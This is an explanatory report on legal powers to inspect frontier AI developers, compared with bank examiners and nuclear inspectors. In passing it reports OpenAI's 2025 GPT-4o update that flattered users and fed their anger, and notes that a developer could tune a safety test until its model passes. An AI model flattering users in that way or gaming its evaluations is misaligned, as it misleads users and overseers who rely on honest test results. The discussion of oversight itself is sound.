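# Legal powers to inspect AI companies: entry, interviews, documents and model access

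## What an inspection power consists of

An inspection power is a legal right that allows a public authority to examine a business even if the business objects. Bank supervisors, nuclear regulators and health-care inspectors routinely use such powers. Powers over companies that develop artificial intelligence are newer and much less consistent. In some places officials may demand documents or enter an office, while in others they see only what a company decides to show them. Most of the interest centres on frontier developers, the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. How much a regulator can learn about one of these companies depends heavily on the wording of the power, because "inspection" covers several rights that legislators grant separately.

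### The parts of the power

An entry power is the right to go onto a company's premises without its consent. In its *Code of Practice* (2014) for British officials, the Home Office uses the term "associated powers" for powers to do anything further once inside, whether to the place, the people or the things there. Officials may use only the associated powers that legislation grants them, so an inspector with only a right of entry could enter an AI company's offices but do nothing else there.

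The statute also has to cover the company. In early 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making sexualised images of real people without their consent, and the images spread on Musk's social network X. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X but not xAI, because the law did not then cover the chatbot's operator, according to The Express Tribune's *French police raid X offices, summon Musk in widening probe* (2026).

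Inspection powers also differ in what triggers them. Some regulators may inspect whenever they think it useful for their work, as the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, may do under the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*. Others need grounds to suspect a breach. Australian federal law has separate standard provisions for monitoring and investigation, and under either an inspector needs the occupier's consent or the corresponding type of warrant, as the Attorney-General's Department explains in *Monitoring and Investigation powers*. Grounds for suspicion are harder to establish with an AI developer than with a restaurant because outsiders see little of the developer's work, so the first sign of a problem will usually have to come from an employee.

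The power to enter premises is probably less useful at an AI company than it sounds, because the records sit on servers, often in another building or country. Much therefore depends on the document power, and on whether it covers records kept elsewhere. The document power is the right to require a company to hand over records or information, with a penalty for refusal. The interview power is the right to question staff or managers. The law may or may not require them to answer, and may or may not allow a manager or company lawyer to sit in.

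The drafters of older statutes did not have AI models in mind when they wrote powers to inspect equipment. Under the English care legislation, an inspector may check the operation of a computer used in connection with records, but such wording would not obviously let an inspector run new tests on an AI model. An inspector would need model access for that, meaning the ability to test or examine a model, which ranges from sending it queries to reading its code and its weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model). The Home Office advises officials not to keep property where a copy would do. This is sensible for paper records, but copying a model's weights creates a risk, because whoever holds a copy can run the model.

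The obstruction penalty is the fine or criminal sanction for blocking an inspection or ignoring a demand. The rest of the power has little effect if the penalty is too small to deter obstruction, and a fine that would deter the owner of a care home is negligible for a company that raises billions of dollars at a time.

Section 40 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* lists safeguards for those being inspected that British ministers may add to an existing power. They include limits on the premises, the hours and the number of inspectors, a period of notice, restrictions on force, and a requirement for a court's permission, called a warrant. The Home Office recommends at least 48 hours' notice in ordinary cases and reminds officials to respect limits on seizing legally privileged material, such as a company's requests for advice from its lawyers. A developer could try to keep much useful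 material from inspectors by running its safety disputes through its legal department.

### Reporting, demanding, entering and searching

Four different arrangements go loosely under the name of inspection. They differ mainly in who does the looking.

Under a duty to report, the company must send the regulator certain information on a fixed date, or after an event such as a serious incident. Its own staff decide whether what happened fits the definition. A power to demand lets the regulator start the process by sending a request for information, which is a written demand for documents or answers by a deadline. Company staff still search the files, and the regulator has to know enough to ask for the right thing. Some requests are not binding. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, a company in the EU may decline a "simple request",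 but any answer it gives must be true. Under a formal decision, it can also be fined for incomplete answers.

A power to enter lets inspectors search a company's premises themselves instead of relying on the company to do it. They can come across a record that nobody thought to request, or talk to an employee whose name appears in no document.

A criminal search gathers evidence of a suspected offence and is normally run by police or prosecutors. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 as part of a criminal investigation that prosecutors had widened to include Grok. The prosecutors also summoned Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and other staff. Bloomberg's *Musk's French X Office Searched in Prosecutor's Grok, Bias Probe* (2026) described the hearings for Musk and Yaccarino as voluntary, but The Express Tribune reported that such summonses are mandatory,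 though harder to enforce against people who live outside France. X complained that the prosecutors were putting pressure on its American management through a French entity whose employees were not the focus of the case. Whether or not that complaint has merit, a search of a branch office can obtain only what that office has.

A regulatory inspection can turn into a search for criminal evidence. The Home Office gives the example of a routine visit that reveals signs of an offence, after which the police code on searches may replace the ordinary code. This matters to employees because, depending on the country, what they tell an inspector about a safety test could be used as evidence against their employer or themselves.

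### What a frontier developer holds

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest list of the evidence inside an AI company in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue for private auditors with deep access, not for state inspection, and several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they have some interest in that conclusion. Their list is just as useful to a government inspector. The table condenses it and adds the legal right an inspector would need to obtain each kind of evidence.

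| Evidence | What it includes | Right an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores, with the prompts, scoring rules and output logs behind them | Document power |
| Incident logs | Internal reports on what went wrong | Document power |
| Board papers | Records of discussions and decisions at board and governance meetings | Document power |
| Internal messages | Approval emails, escalation threads, chat about safety-relevant events | Document power wide enough for informal records |
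| Private talks with staff | Interviews with testers, managers, executives and directors | Interview power |
| Models used only inside the company | Unreleased models, earlier saved versions ("checkpoints"), versions with few safeguards | Model access |

Companies publish some of their test results. For a big launch, they commonly issue a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety testing. Brundage and colleagues object that such public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets readers judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. An inspector with the power to demand documents can partly fill these gaps by asking for the raw logs.

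Leadership and safety culture are harder to assess. An inspector wants to know who raised a concern, who heard it, how they responded and what was decided, but companies have little reason to publish any of that. When a chief executive settles a disagreement, the evidence is in messages, in minutes if the matter reached a formal meeting, and in the memories of the people who were overruled.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks querying the model and reading a limited set of company documents, and cannot detect a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. Level 2 adds interviews across several departments and records of governance decisions, which give the auditor a fair chance of finding such gaps in the areas the auditor examines. Level 3 adds continuous access to internal safety communications. Level 4, which Brundage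 and colleagues consider infeasible for now, adds regular unannounced inspections.

Evidence of this kind has reached the public largely through lawsuits. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (Reuters, January 2026) describes internal Meta documents from a case that New Mexico's attorney general brought over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The state obtained them through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a trial. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (Aaj News, 2026) includes longer extracts. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to chatbots that would let adults conduct romances with under-age characters. That March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

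Meta's spokesman accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that the same papers show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. The filing included nothing Zuckerberg had written. His views came second-hand, through colleagues' messages and a meeting summary. An inspector who read only the documents would have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to want interviews too. The process was also slow, with about two years between the messages and their publication.

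Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury heard in the spring of 2026, brought out emails, diary entries and text messages. Witnesses including two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, was truthful, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The jury also heard from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, according to Piedmont Exedra. But the dispute was over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so evidence about safety came out only as far as the lawyers on each side found it useful.

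Models used only inside a company are even harder for outsiders to examine. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Outsiders cannot query such a model, and if companies write system cards for launches, an unreleased model may never get one. An inspector could learn a lot about a company's safety culture from how staff treat the model, including what they let it connect to, which safeguards they leave on, and who has to approve a new use. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and the fact that so many people would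 talk only anonymously is an argument for letting inspectors hold interviews in private.

### The test case

A single imagined case makes it possible to compare powers that legislators wrote for very different industries. A regulator hears that a developer has released a model over the objections of the staff who tested it. The regulator makes four demands:

1. to enter the office unannounced;
2. to interview the testers in private;
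3. to obtain the messages and test records;
4. to examine the model version as tested.

A milder version of this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, turned out to flatter users and feed their doubts and anger. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before launch, but some expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, started to withdraw it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. As far as the account shows, the testers had not opposed the release outright, and outsiders know about their doubts because the company chose to publish them.

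The case for arriving unannounced is that people behave differently when they expect a visitor. The Home Office accepts that an inspector may need to do so to avoid "a manufactured or pre-prepared impression". With advance notice, staff at a software company could delete messages or agree on a shared account of events. Under Article 75a, the EU's AI Office can order companies to preserve records, which guards against deletion but does not stop staff from coordinating their accounts.

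Private interviews are most useful when an objection never became a formal finding. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its hands-on testers had not named it as a problem; some were more worried about a change in tone and style. A regulator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the launch was sound. In interviews, the testers could have explained what bothered them, how strongly they had said so and to whom.

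Messages and test records establish the order of events, including what the testers wrote before the release, who read it, and what reason anyone gave for going ahead. Inspectors can also use them to check the interviews, because people who turned out to be right tend to remember stating their views more clearly than they did.

The first obstacle to examining a model is finding the right version. OpenAI began a full rollback of the GPT-4o update on 28 April and finished it in about a day, so a regulator who opened ChatGPT that weekend would have examined a different model from the updated one. The released version may also differ from the one testers saw, since developers add safeguards before release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have versions with few safeguards as well, because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do.

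*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which is about a company's own auditors, warns that wider access to weights could lead to catastrophic misuse or threats to national security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders work on the company's premises or in a secure test environment, built so that the company cannot watch or influence the tests. In the case of the overruled testers, querying a saved copy under those conditions would probably be enough, and the regulator would not need to take the weights away. This works only if the company has kept the copy and somebody can establish that it is the version the testers used. Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical signatures of a model's behaviour for a related problem, confirming that the model an auditor examines is the one the public is using.

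## Bank examiners and their rights of access since 1864

Bank examiners inspect healthy banks as well as troubled ones, and they do not need a complaint or a suspicion to do so. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure gives the usual justification, which is that the aims of a bank's board and managers do not fully match those of the public. Routine access also makes a regulator less dependent on tip-offs from employees, because an examiner who already reads the company's papers may find a dispute without being told about it.

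### The American power

The American power dates from the National Bank Act of 1864. Its current text is 12 U.S.C. 481, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*. It requires the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, to appoint examiners to examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. An examiner may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, and must write a full report on its condition.

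Until 1980 the law required the Comptroller to examine each national bank twice every calendar year, though from 1956 the Comptroller could skip at most one examination every two years. A fixed minimum has some merit, because a regulator under pressure to go easy on an industry cannot quietly stop examining it.

In 1933 Congress extended the power to a bank's affiliates, so far as examiners need to understand their dealings with the bank. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and may forfeit its "rights, privileges, and franchises", which would put it out of business. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers with complicated corporate structures, because a regulator could penalize a company within its reach when an affiliate outside its reach withholds information.

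The Comptroller also has a milder sanction, which is to publish the examiner's report. The Comptroller may do this, after giving 90 days' notice, if a bank has not acted on the examiner's recommendations within 120 days. Publication might well frighten depositors, so the threat probably works best when the Comptroller never has to carry it out. Under 18 USC 1906, examiners commit a crime if they disclose borrowers' names or collateral to outsiders. AI developers would want at least as much protection for their model weights and security arrangements.

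### Privileged papers

Legal privilege can keep a company's internal disputes from inspectors. American companies have a further reason to rely on it because, in most settings, a company that shows a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from anyone else, including people who are suing the company. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 federal appeals court decision holding that such a disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large".

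Courts have applied this rule even to organisations that felt they had no choice. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged papers to Department of Defense auditors and later argued that it had done so involuntarily. The court disagreed because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives its supervisor privileged information in the course of supervision can still assert the privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that this spares banks from having to choose between obeying the supervisor and keeping the privilege. The protection covers only disclosures to agencies that Congress lists. An article on Mondaq recounts that an earlier version omitted the newer Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had to argue that Congress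 meant it to have the same authority as the other regulators. The current version names the Bureau. A new AI regulator would need to be named in a similar provision from the start, or developers' lawyers would have a sound reason to advise against cooperation.

Lawyers disagree about whether a bank must hand over privileged papers. An article on JD Supra, another legal site, argues that bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine all their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite, because clients will not be frank with their lawyers unless the conversation stays private. The exemption does not settle this, since it deals with what happens after a bank has submitted something, but it does remove the best practical excuse for refusing.

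### The British powers, from letter to warrant

Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives a more graduated set of powers to two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). These powers apply mainly to "authorised persons", meaning firms with permission to carry on financial business.

Section 165 lets either regulator send an authorised firm a written demand for specified information or documents, with a reasonable deadline. The regulator must reasonably need the material for its work, but it does not have to suspect wrongdoing. It can make the same demand of other companies in the firm's group and of firms that have given up their authorisation.

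Under a related power in section 165A, the PRA can demand information from a business that provides a service to an authorised firm, if the service or its failure would seriously threaten the stability of the British financial system. This could conceivably already cover an AI developer whose model ran a large part of British banking. The PRA would normally have to give its reasons and let the company respond first, and it could ask only about matters relevant to financial stability, which would exclude most of what a safety regulator wants to know.

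Section 166 of the Act helps a regulator that lacks the expertise to judge what it receives. The regulator can order the firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or it can appoint the expert itself. The firm, and anyone who has provided services to it on the matter in question, must give the expert all reasonable assistance. If they refuse, the regulator can seek an injunction. The firm pays for an expert it hires, and the regulator may make rules to recover the cost of one it appoints.

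The skilled-person report is probably the British power that would transfer best to AI. Few governments employ enough people who can test a frontier model, and this power would let a regulator use outside experts at the developer's expense. The developer's cloud provider and outside testers would also have to help those experts. The main worry is independence, because there are few suitable experts and many would hope to work for the developer again. A regulator can reduce that problem by appointing the experts itself.

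Compelled interviews come with a formal investigation. *Information Gathering and Investigations* (2020), the part of the Act that contains these powers, as it stood in July 2020, provides for several kinds:

- A general investigation into a firm's business needs only "good reason". Under section 171, the investigator can require the firm and people connected with it to attend and answer questions.
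- Where circumstances suggest certain breaches or offences, section 172 adds people with no connection to the firm, if questioning them is necessary or expedient.
- For suspected insider dealing, market manipulation and some other offences, section 173 covers anyone who may have relevant information, and the investigator can demand any other help that the person can reasonably give.

The regulator must normally tell the firm in writing that it has appointed an investigator, and why. It can skip this notice in some cases, including when it believes the notice would frustrate an investigation into a suspected breach.

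Under section 174, prosecutors in a criminal trial generally cannot use a compelled statement against the person who made it, although they can if the charge is lying to the investigator. This makes it easier for employees to be candid about decisions they took part in, but it helps much less if their main fear is losing their job.

The regulator needs a warrant under section 176 to enter by force. A justice of the peace can issue one if a person has ignored a demand and the material is on the premises. The justice can also issue one before any demand if the premises belong to an authorised firm and there are reasonable grounds to believe the firm would refuse the demand or remove, tamper with or destroy the material. A separate ground covers serious offences. A police constable carries out the search. The regulator's staff can take part if the warrant allows it, but only under the constable's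 supervision.

The penalties fall on individuals as well as firms. If a firm ignores a demand without reasonable excuse, a court can treat the firm and its directors as if they were in contempt of court. Destroying or hiding relevant documents, or giving false answers, carries up to two years in prison. Obstructing a warrant carried only three months in the 2020 text, so an executive risked less prison time by blocking a search than by destroying documents.

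### What a licence adds

Because a bank cannot operate without official permission, even an examiner's informal request has some force. A large bank would worry far more about the possible loss of its franchise than about the American penalty of $5,000 a day. In Britain, senior staff also need approval, and regulators can investigate whether someone is still a "fit and proper person" for a role. A manager who misleads an examiner may therefore be risking a career in finance.

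Threatening to revoke a large bank's licence has limited force, because closing the bank would hurt its depositors and borrowers, and everyone involved knows that the supervisor would rather not do it. The licence gives the supervisor more influence over the course of a long relationship, in which the bank will need the supervisor's goodwill again next year.

Some proposals would have governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks, and New York has placed its AI oversight in its financial regulator. But American frontier developers, unlike national banks, have no federal charter that the government could revoke. If governments copied the powers of bank examiners without also requiring a licence, developers would have less to lose by refusing access, and financial penalties would have to be far larger to compensate.

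### Dutch inspections of behaviour and culture

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has used its access to study how bankers make decisions. It was the first supervisor to target culture and behaviour as risk factors, according to a column on VoxEU, an economic policy site. The scale of the 2008 financial crisis persuaded DNB that facts and figures were no longer enough and that it needed to look at "the people who pull the strings", in the words of its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*.

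DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* describes how the work started, with roughly 30 surveys of banks, insurers and pension funds from May 2011. By 2015 DNB had carried out about 50 examinations. Its *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers another 19 banks examined later, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. The team is small for the number of institutions. FINSIA, a professional body for finance workers in Australia and New Zealand, reported that 13 experts had carried out about 100 assessments over eight years.

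Unlike ordinary bank examinations, these usually follow a specific worry about an institution. DNB examines a group, most often the executive or supervisory board, and avoids singling out individuals. Its experts use the image of an iceberg. The visible part is how people take decisions, lead and communicate. The part below the water is the relations within the group and its members' shared beliefs, which DNB uses to explain the visible behaviour. For example, an examiner might start from a rushed decision and trace it to a board whose members avoid disagreeing with each other.

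Several of the findings would be familiar to an AI safety tester whose objections had been overruled. At half of the 19 banks, the executive board's decision-making and the role of the supervisory board were a problem. Risk and compliance staff often joined the discussion too late to challenge a decision, and busy agendas left little time for them. One bank had put risk management high on its agenda, but its leaders gave close attention only to commercial successes and no explicit attention to deals that staff had blocked as too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more. At another bank, frustration about cooperation between teams surfaced only "in the corridors and at the coffee machine", so examiners could hardly have learned of it from board minutes.

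About half of the banks viewed their own risk culture optimistically, and these banks had even less critical discussion than the others. If AI companies are similar, a developer's confidence in its safety culture is poor evidence that the culture is good.

DNB also reports progress since 2015, including better preparation for decisions at most of the banks. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to its inspections, since DNB counts rising expectations in society as another important cause. DNB also mostly chose banks that already worried it, so its findings may make the average bank look worse than it is. Wijnand Nuijts, who led the team, told FINSIA that the approach was no panacea. Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is wary of focusing too much on culture and prefers to talk about governance and behaviour, according to Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*.

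### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 suggests that giving examiners access is not enough. SVB served mostly technology and life-science companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. SVB then had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, meaning problems that examiners had reported to the bank and that it had not finished fixing. Similar banks had about a third as many.

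The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, published its review of the bank's failure in April 2023. Its four main conclusions were that the bank was badly managed, that supervisors did not fully grasp the risks, that they acted too slowly, and that rules and supervision were weakened after 2018. None was about examiners being refused access.

Part of the trouble was that supervisors did not recognize the bank's risks. In May 2021 they rated its liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as "Strong". One of their standard measures made its deposits look stable, although they were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts whose owners had strong reason to pull their money out in a run. Supervisors also did not regard interest rates as a material risk to the bank until late 2022, even though it had been breaching its own long-term limits on that risk on and off since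 2017. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly.

Supervisors' failure to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is more troubling, because better access would not have prevented it. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but raised them only as advice or in spoken remarks until a formal finding in November 2022. In November 2021 they had identified six basic problems with liquidity. Staff then wondered whether they could reasonably change a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old. Supervisors later spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In mid-February 2023, a briefing for the Federal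 Reserve's board named SVB as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one. They also tended to seek consensus between the regional office in San Francisco and the board's staff in Washington. Some caution is warranted because the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct and put part of the blame on policy choices of earlier years. But it was also admitting faults against its own interest, and the dates in the review are hard to dispute.

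*JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), a critic's testimony to the House Oversight Committee, argues instead that bank supervision had drifted into something like management consulting and lost sight of core financial risks, so simply making it tougher would not help. The record partly supports this. The draft agreement with the bank covered information technology, outside suppliers and internal audit as well as liquidity, while examiners made no formal finding on interest-rate risk for years. But weak management was a large part of why the bank failed, so examiners had good reason to look at it. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) takes a position between these views, recommending guidance that requires supervisors to assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

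An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way. It could collect dozens of findings about a developer's procedures and still hesitate to stop a release, particularly if it had approved of the developer a few months before. A rule that certain findings trigger action by a fixed date would make it harder to hesitate, but would also lead to some unnecessary interventions.

### The four demands at a bank

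Suppose a bank has launched a product over the objections of its own risk analysts, and its supervisor makes the same four demands as in the AI test case.

The first is to enter the office unannounced. The American statute neither requires notice before an examination nor expressly mentions arriving without it. A British regulator would need a warrant to force its way in, and an overruled objection would not by itself be grounds for one. However, an officer with written authorisation can require specified documents "without delay", which is a fairly good substitute because it leaves the bank little time to tidy its files.

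Examiners' power to interview a bank's analysts in private is uncertain. US examiners can question a bank's "officers and agents" under oath, whereas the 1933 text on affiliates also lists directors and employees. On the wording alone, a junior analyst at the bank itself might fall outside this power. British investigators can compel a wider range of people to answer once a formal investigation has begun. Neither country's provisions settle whether the bank's lawyer may sit in, and an analyst who has just lost an argument with management might say less with the lawyer present.

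The demand for messages and records is the easiest to meet. The phrase "all the affairs of the bank" plainly includes emails about a product launch. In Britain a written demand under section 165 would be enough, and if somebody else holds the documents, the regulator can get them from that person instead.

A bank's closest equivalent to an AI model is the software it uses to forecast its own risks. Examiners do assess such software, and in November 2022 they told SVB that its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable". In April 2022, when the simulations showed the bank breaching a risk limit, managers changed the assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there instead of reducing the risk. An examiner who saw only the later results would have missed the breach. An AI developer could similarly adjust a safety test until its model passed, so an inspector needs earlier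 versions of both the test and the model.

Testing a frontier model takes specialised staff, a good deal of computing power and a secure place to work, whereas an expert who has the data and the assumptions can rerun a bank's forecast fairly easily. An American examiner could argue that the power to examine "all the affairs" of a bank covers all of this, but that power has no detailed rules for such a test. In Britain, a regulator would most naturally use a skilled person, because the firm must give that expert whatever help is reasonable. A court would probably have to decide whether that includes running the model.

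## Nuclear inspectors and their rights of access since 1954

American nuclear regulators observe the companies they supervise more closely than most bank examiners do, because some of their inspectors work at the plants every day. They gained this access gradually, largely because of one accident.

### From visits to resident inspectors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but only under licence. It let the Atomic Energy Commission inspect licensees and subpoena witnesses and documents. The Commission published its inspection rule in January 1956. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975 and still uses a much-amended version of that rule (10 CFR 50.70).

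At first, inspectors travelled to the plants from regional offices. In 1977 the NRC approved a programme of resident inspectors, NRC employees who work permanently at the site they inspect. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators misunderstood what was happening inside it. The NRC then extended the programme to every operating plant, and each now has two resident inspectors.

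The current rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires an operator to give the inspectors a rent-free office with heating, light and cleaning. The office must have full access to the plant, and nobody outside should be able to see or overhear what goes on in it. For a site with one reactor, the NRC suggests 250 square feet and supplies its own furniture.

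Resident inspectors have "immediate unfettered access" to the plant, equivalent to that of its regular employees, once they have shown identification and complied with the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Visiting inspectors whom the NRC's regional office has named in advance have the same access. Since 1988, the NRC has also required operators of power reactors to make sure that their employees and contractors do not tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, staff at the gate could warn their colleagues, and an unannounced visit would lose much of its benefit.

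The rule also covers records, activities and nuclear materials that relate to the licence and that the NRC needs to see for its work. American courts more readily accept warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries such as this one. Nuclear operators, like banks, need a licence, so they are unlikely to refuse an inspection outright.

### What the resident inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

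The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident despite having inspectors on site. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole beside it about the size of a pineapple. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, probably for several years, and eaten through roughly six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant.

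The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew about boric acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors that kept clogging. They did not realise that these could be signs of severe corrosion, so they did not fully report them to NRC colleagues who might have understood. An NRC task force had concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable, and that the NRC, the operator and the wider industry had failed to follow up properly on similar problems elsewhere.

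The NRC also missed a chance to find the hole a little earlier. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. The operator had also misled the NRC about its earlier examinations of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

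The inquiries blamed the plant's safety culture as well as its technical procedures. The operator's own review found that managers had focused on production and done only the minimum that regulations required, so staff came to accept equipment in poor condition. The Government Accountability Office criticised the NRC for having no direct way to assess such attitudes. The NRC later made safety culture part of its regular oversight. In 2026 it sent a "chilling effect letter" to Holtec, a nuclear company, after an inspection found a "chilled work environment", the NRC's term for a workplace where staff are reluctant to raise safety concerns.

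Davis-Besse is good evidence that being on site is not enough. A resident inspector sees a great deal but also gets used to it, and a generalist may need a specialist's help to tell a minor problem from a sign of a serious one. An inspector at an AI developer could likewise hear staff discuss an odd test result for weeks without understanding why it mattered. Still, the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse picked up clues that would probably never have appeared in a formal report to the NRC. The failure was in interpreting those clues and passing them on.

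### Fewer inspection hours since 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner oversight programme, described in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Together with changes from 2025 and others proposed for security, the programme reduces baseline inspection hours, the minimum for every plant, by 38 percent. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, who take on some of the work of visiting regional teams. Inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient, and will write up fewer findings of very low safety significance.

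The NRC justifies this by saying that performance has improved since 2000 and that some kinds of inspection take a lot of time and find very little. This is a reasonable argument, but the NRC had also rated Davis-Besse a good performer before 2002. If inspectors find little, the plant may be safe, or they may be failing to recognise the problems they see. Minor findings can also be useful when considered together, as the deposits and the clogged monitors would have been.

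In April 2026 the commissioners also decided to stop leading the security drills in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. By 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An AI regulator short of staff might similarly stop testing models and instead watch developers test them. This would save money but give developers more control over what the regulator saw.

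The legal right of access remains strong. The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, published in March 2026, also require operators to give its inspectors "unfettered access". A regulator can therefore keep all its legal powers and still learn less each year because it uses them less.

### Confidential reviews by the industry

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants. They watch people work, interview them and give the plant a grade, which INPO shares with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

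The argument for secrecy is that people admit more when they do not expect their admissions to be reported in a newspaper or used in a lawsuit. A plant manager can describe a near miss to an INPO team and get advice from someone who has dealt with the same problem. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had asked the NRC for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The court let the NRC withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

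The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no power to shut a plant, but it has some influence. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how chief executives whose plants received poor grades were embarrassed in front of their peers. The executives also shared an interest in strict standards, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. If necessary, INPO could count on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to deal with a company that ignored its advice.

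The main objection is that outsiders can do little to check the quality of the reviews. INPO's teams also visited Davis-Besse during the years of the leak, and the corrosion continued. Secrecy may encourage candour, but it also protects reviewers from criticism when they miss something.

AI developers would probably find it harder to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) than the comparison with nuclear power suggests. Nuclear plants mostly use similar, well-known technology, and many of their owners historically served separate territories, so the owners revealed little to competitors by letting in an engineer from another company. Frontier developers compete directly for the same customers and researchers. They might accept a confidential review from a neutral body, but would be much more reluctant to show an unreleased model to a rival's staff.

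### Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation

In Britain, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation get their powers from Schedule 8 to the *Energy Act 2013*, which is more detailed than the American rule. As the Schedule stood at the end of 2020, an inspector could enter any premises at a reasonable time if there was reason to think this necessary, or at any hour if the situation might be dangerous or delay might harm nuclear security. Inspectors needed a warrant only for private homes, and could enter those without one if they thought there might be danger. They could bring outside experts and equipment, and a police constable if they expected serious obstruction.

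Inspectors can question anyone who may have relevant information, and can require that person to sign a declaration that the answers are true. The answers are not admissible as evidence against that person, or their spouse or civil partner, in any proceedings. This protection is broader than the one for people who answer financial investigators, which mainly concerns criminal trials.

Stopping someone from answering an inspector's questions is also an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. A similar provision would be useful at AI companies, where a tester's manager may have more to lose from an interview than the tester does.

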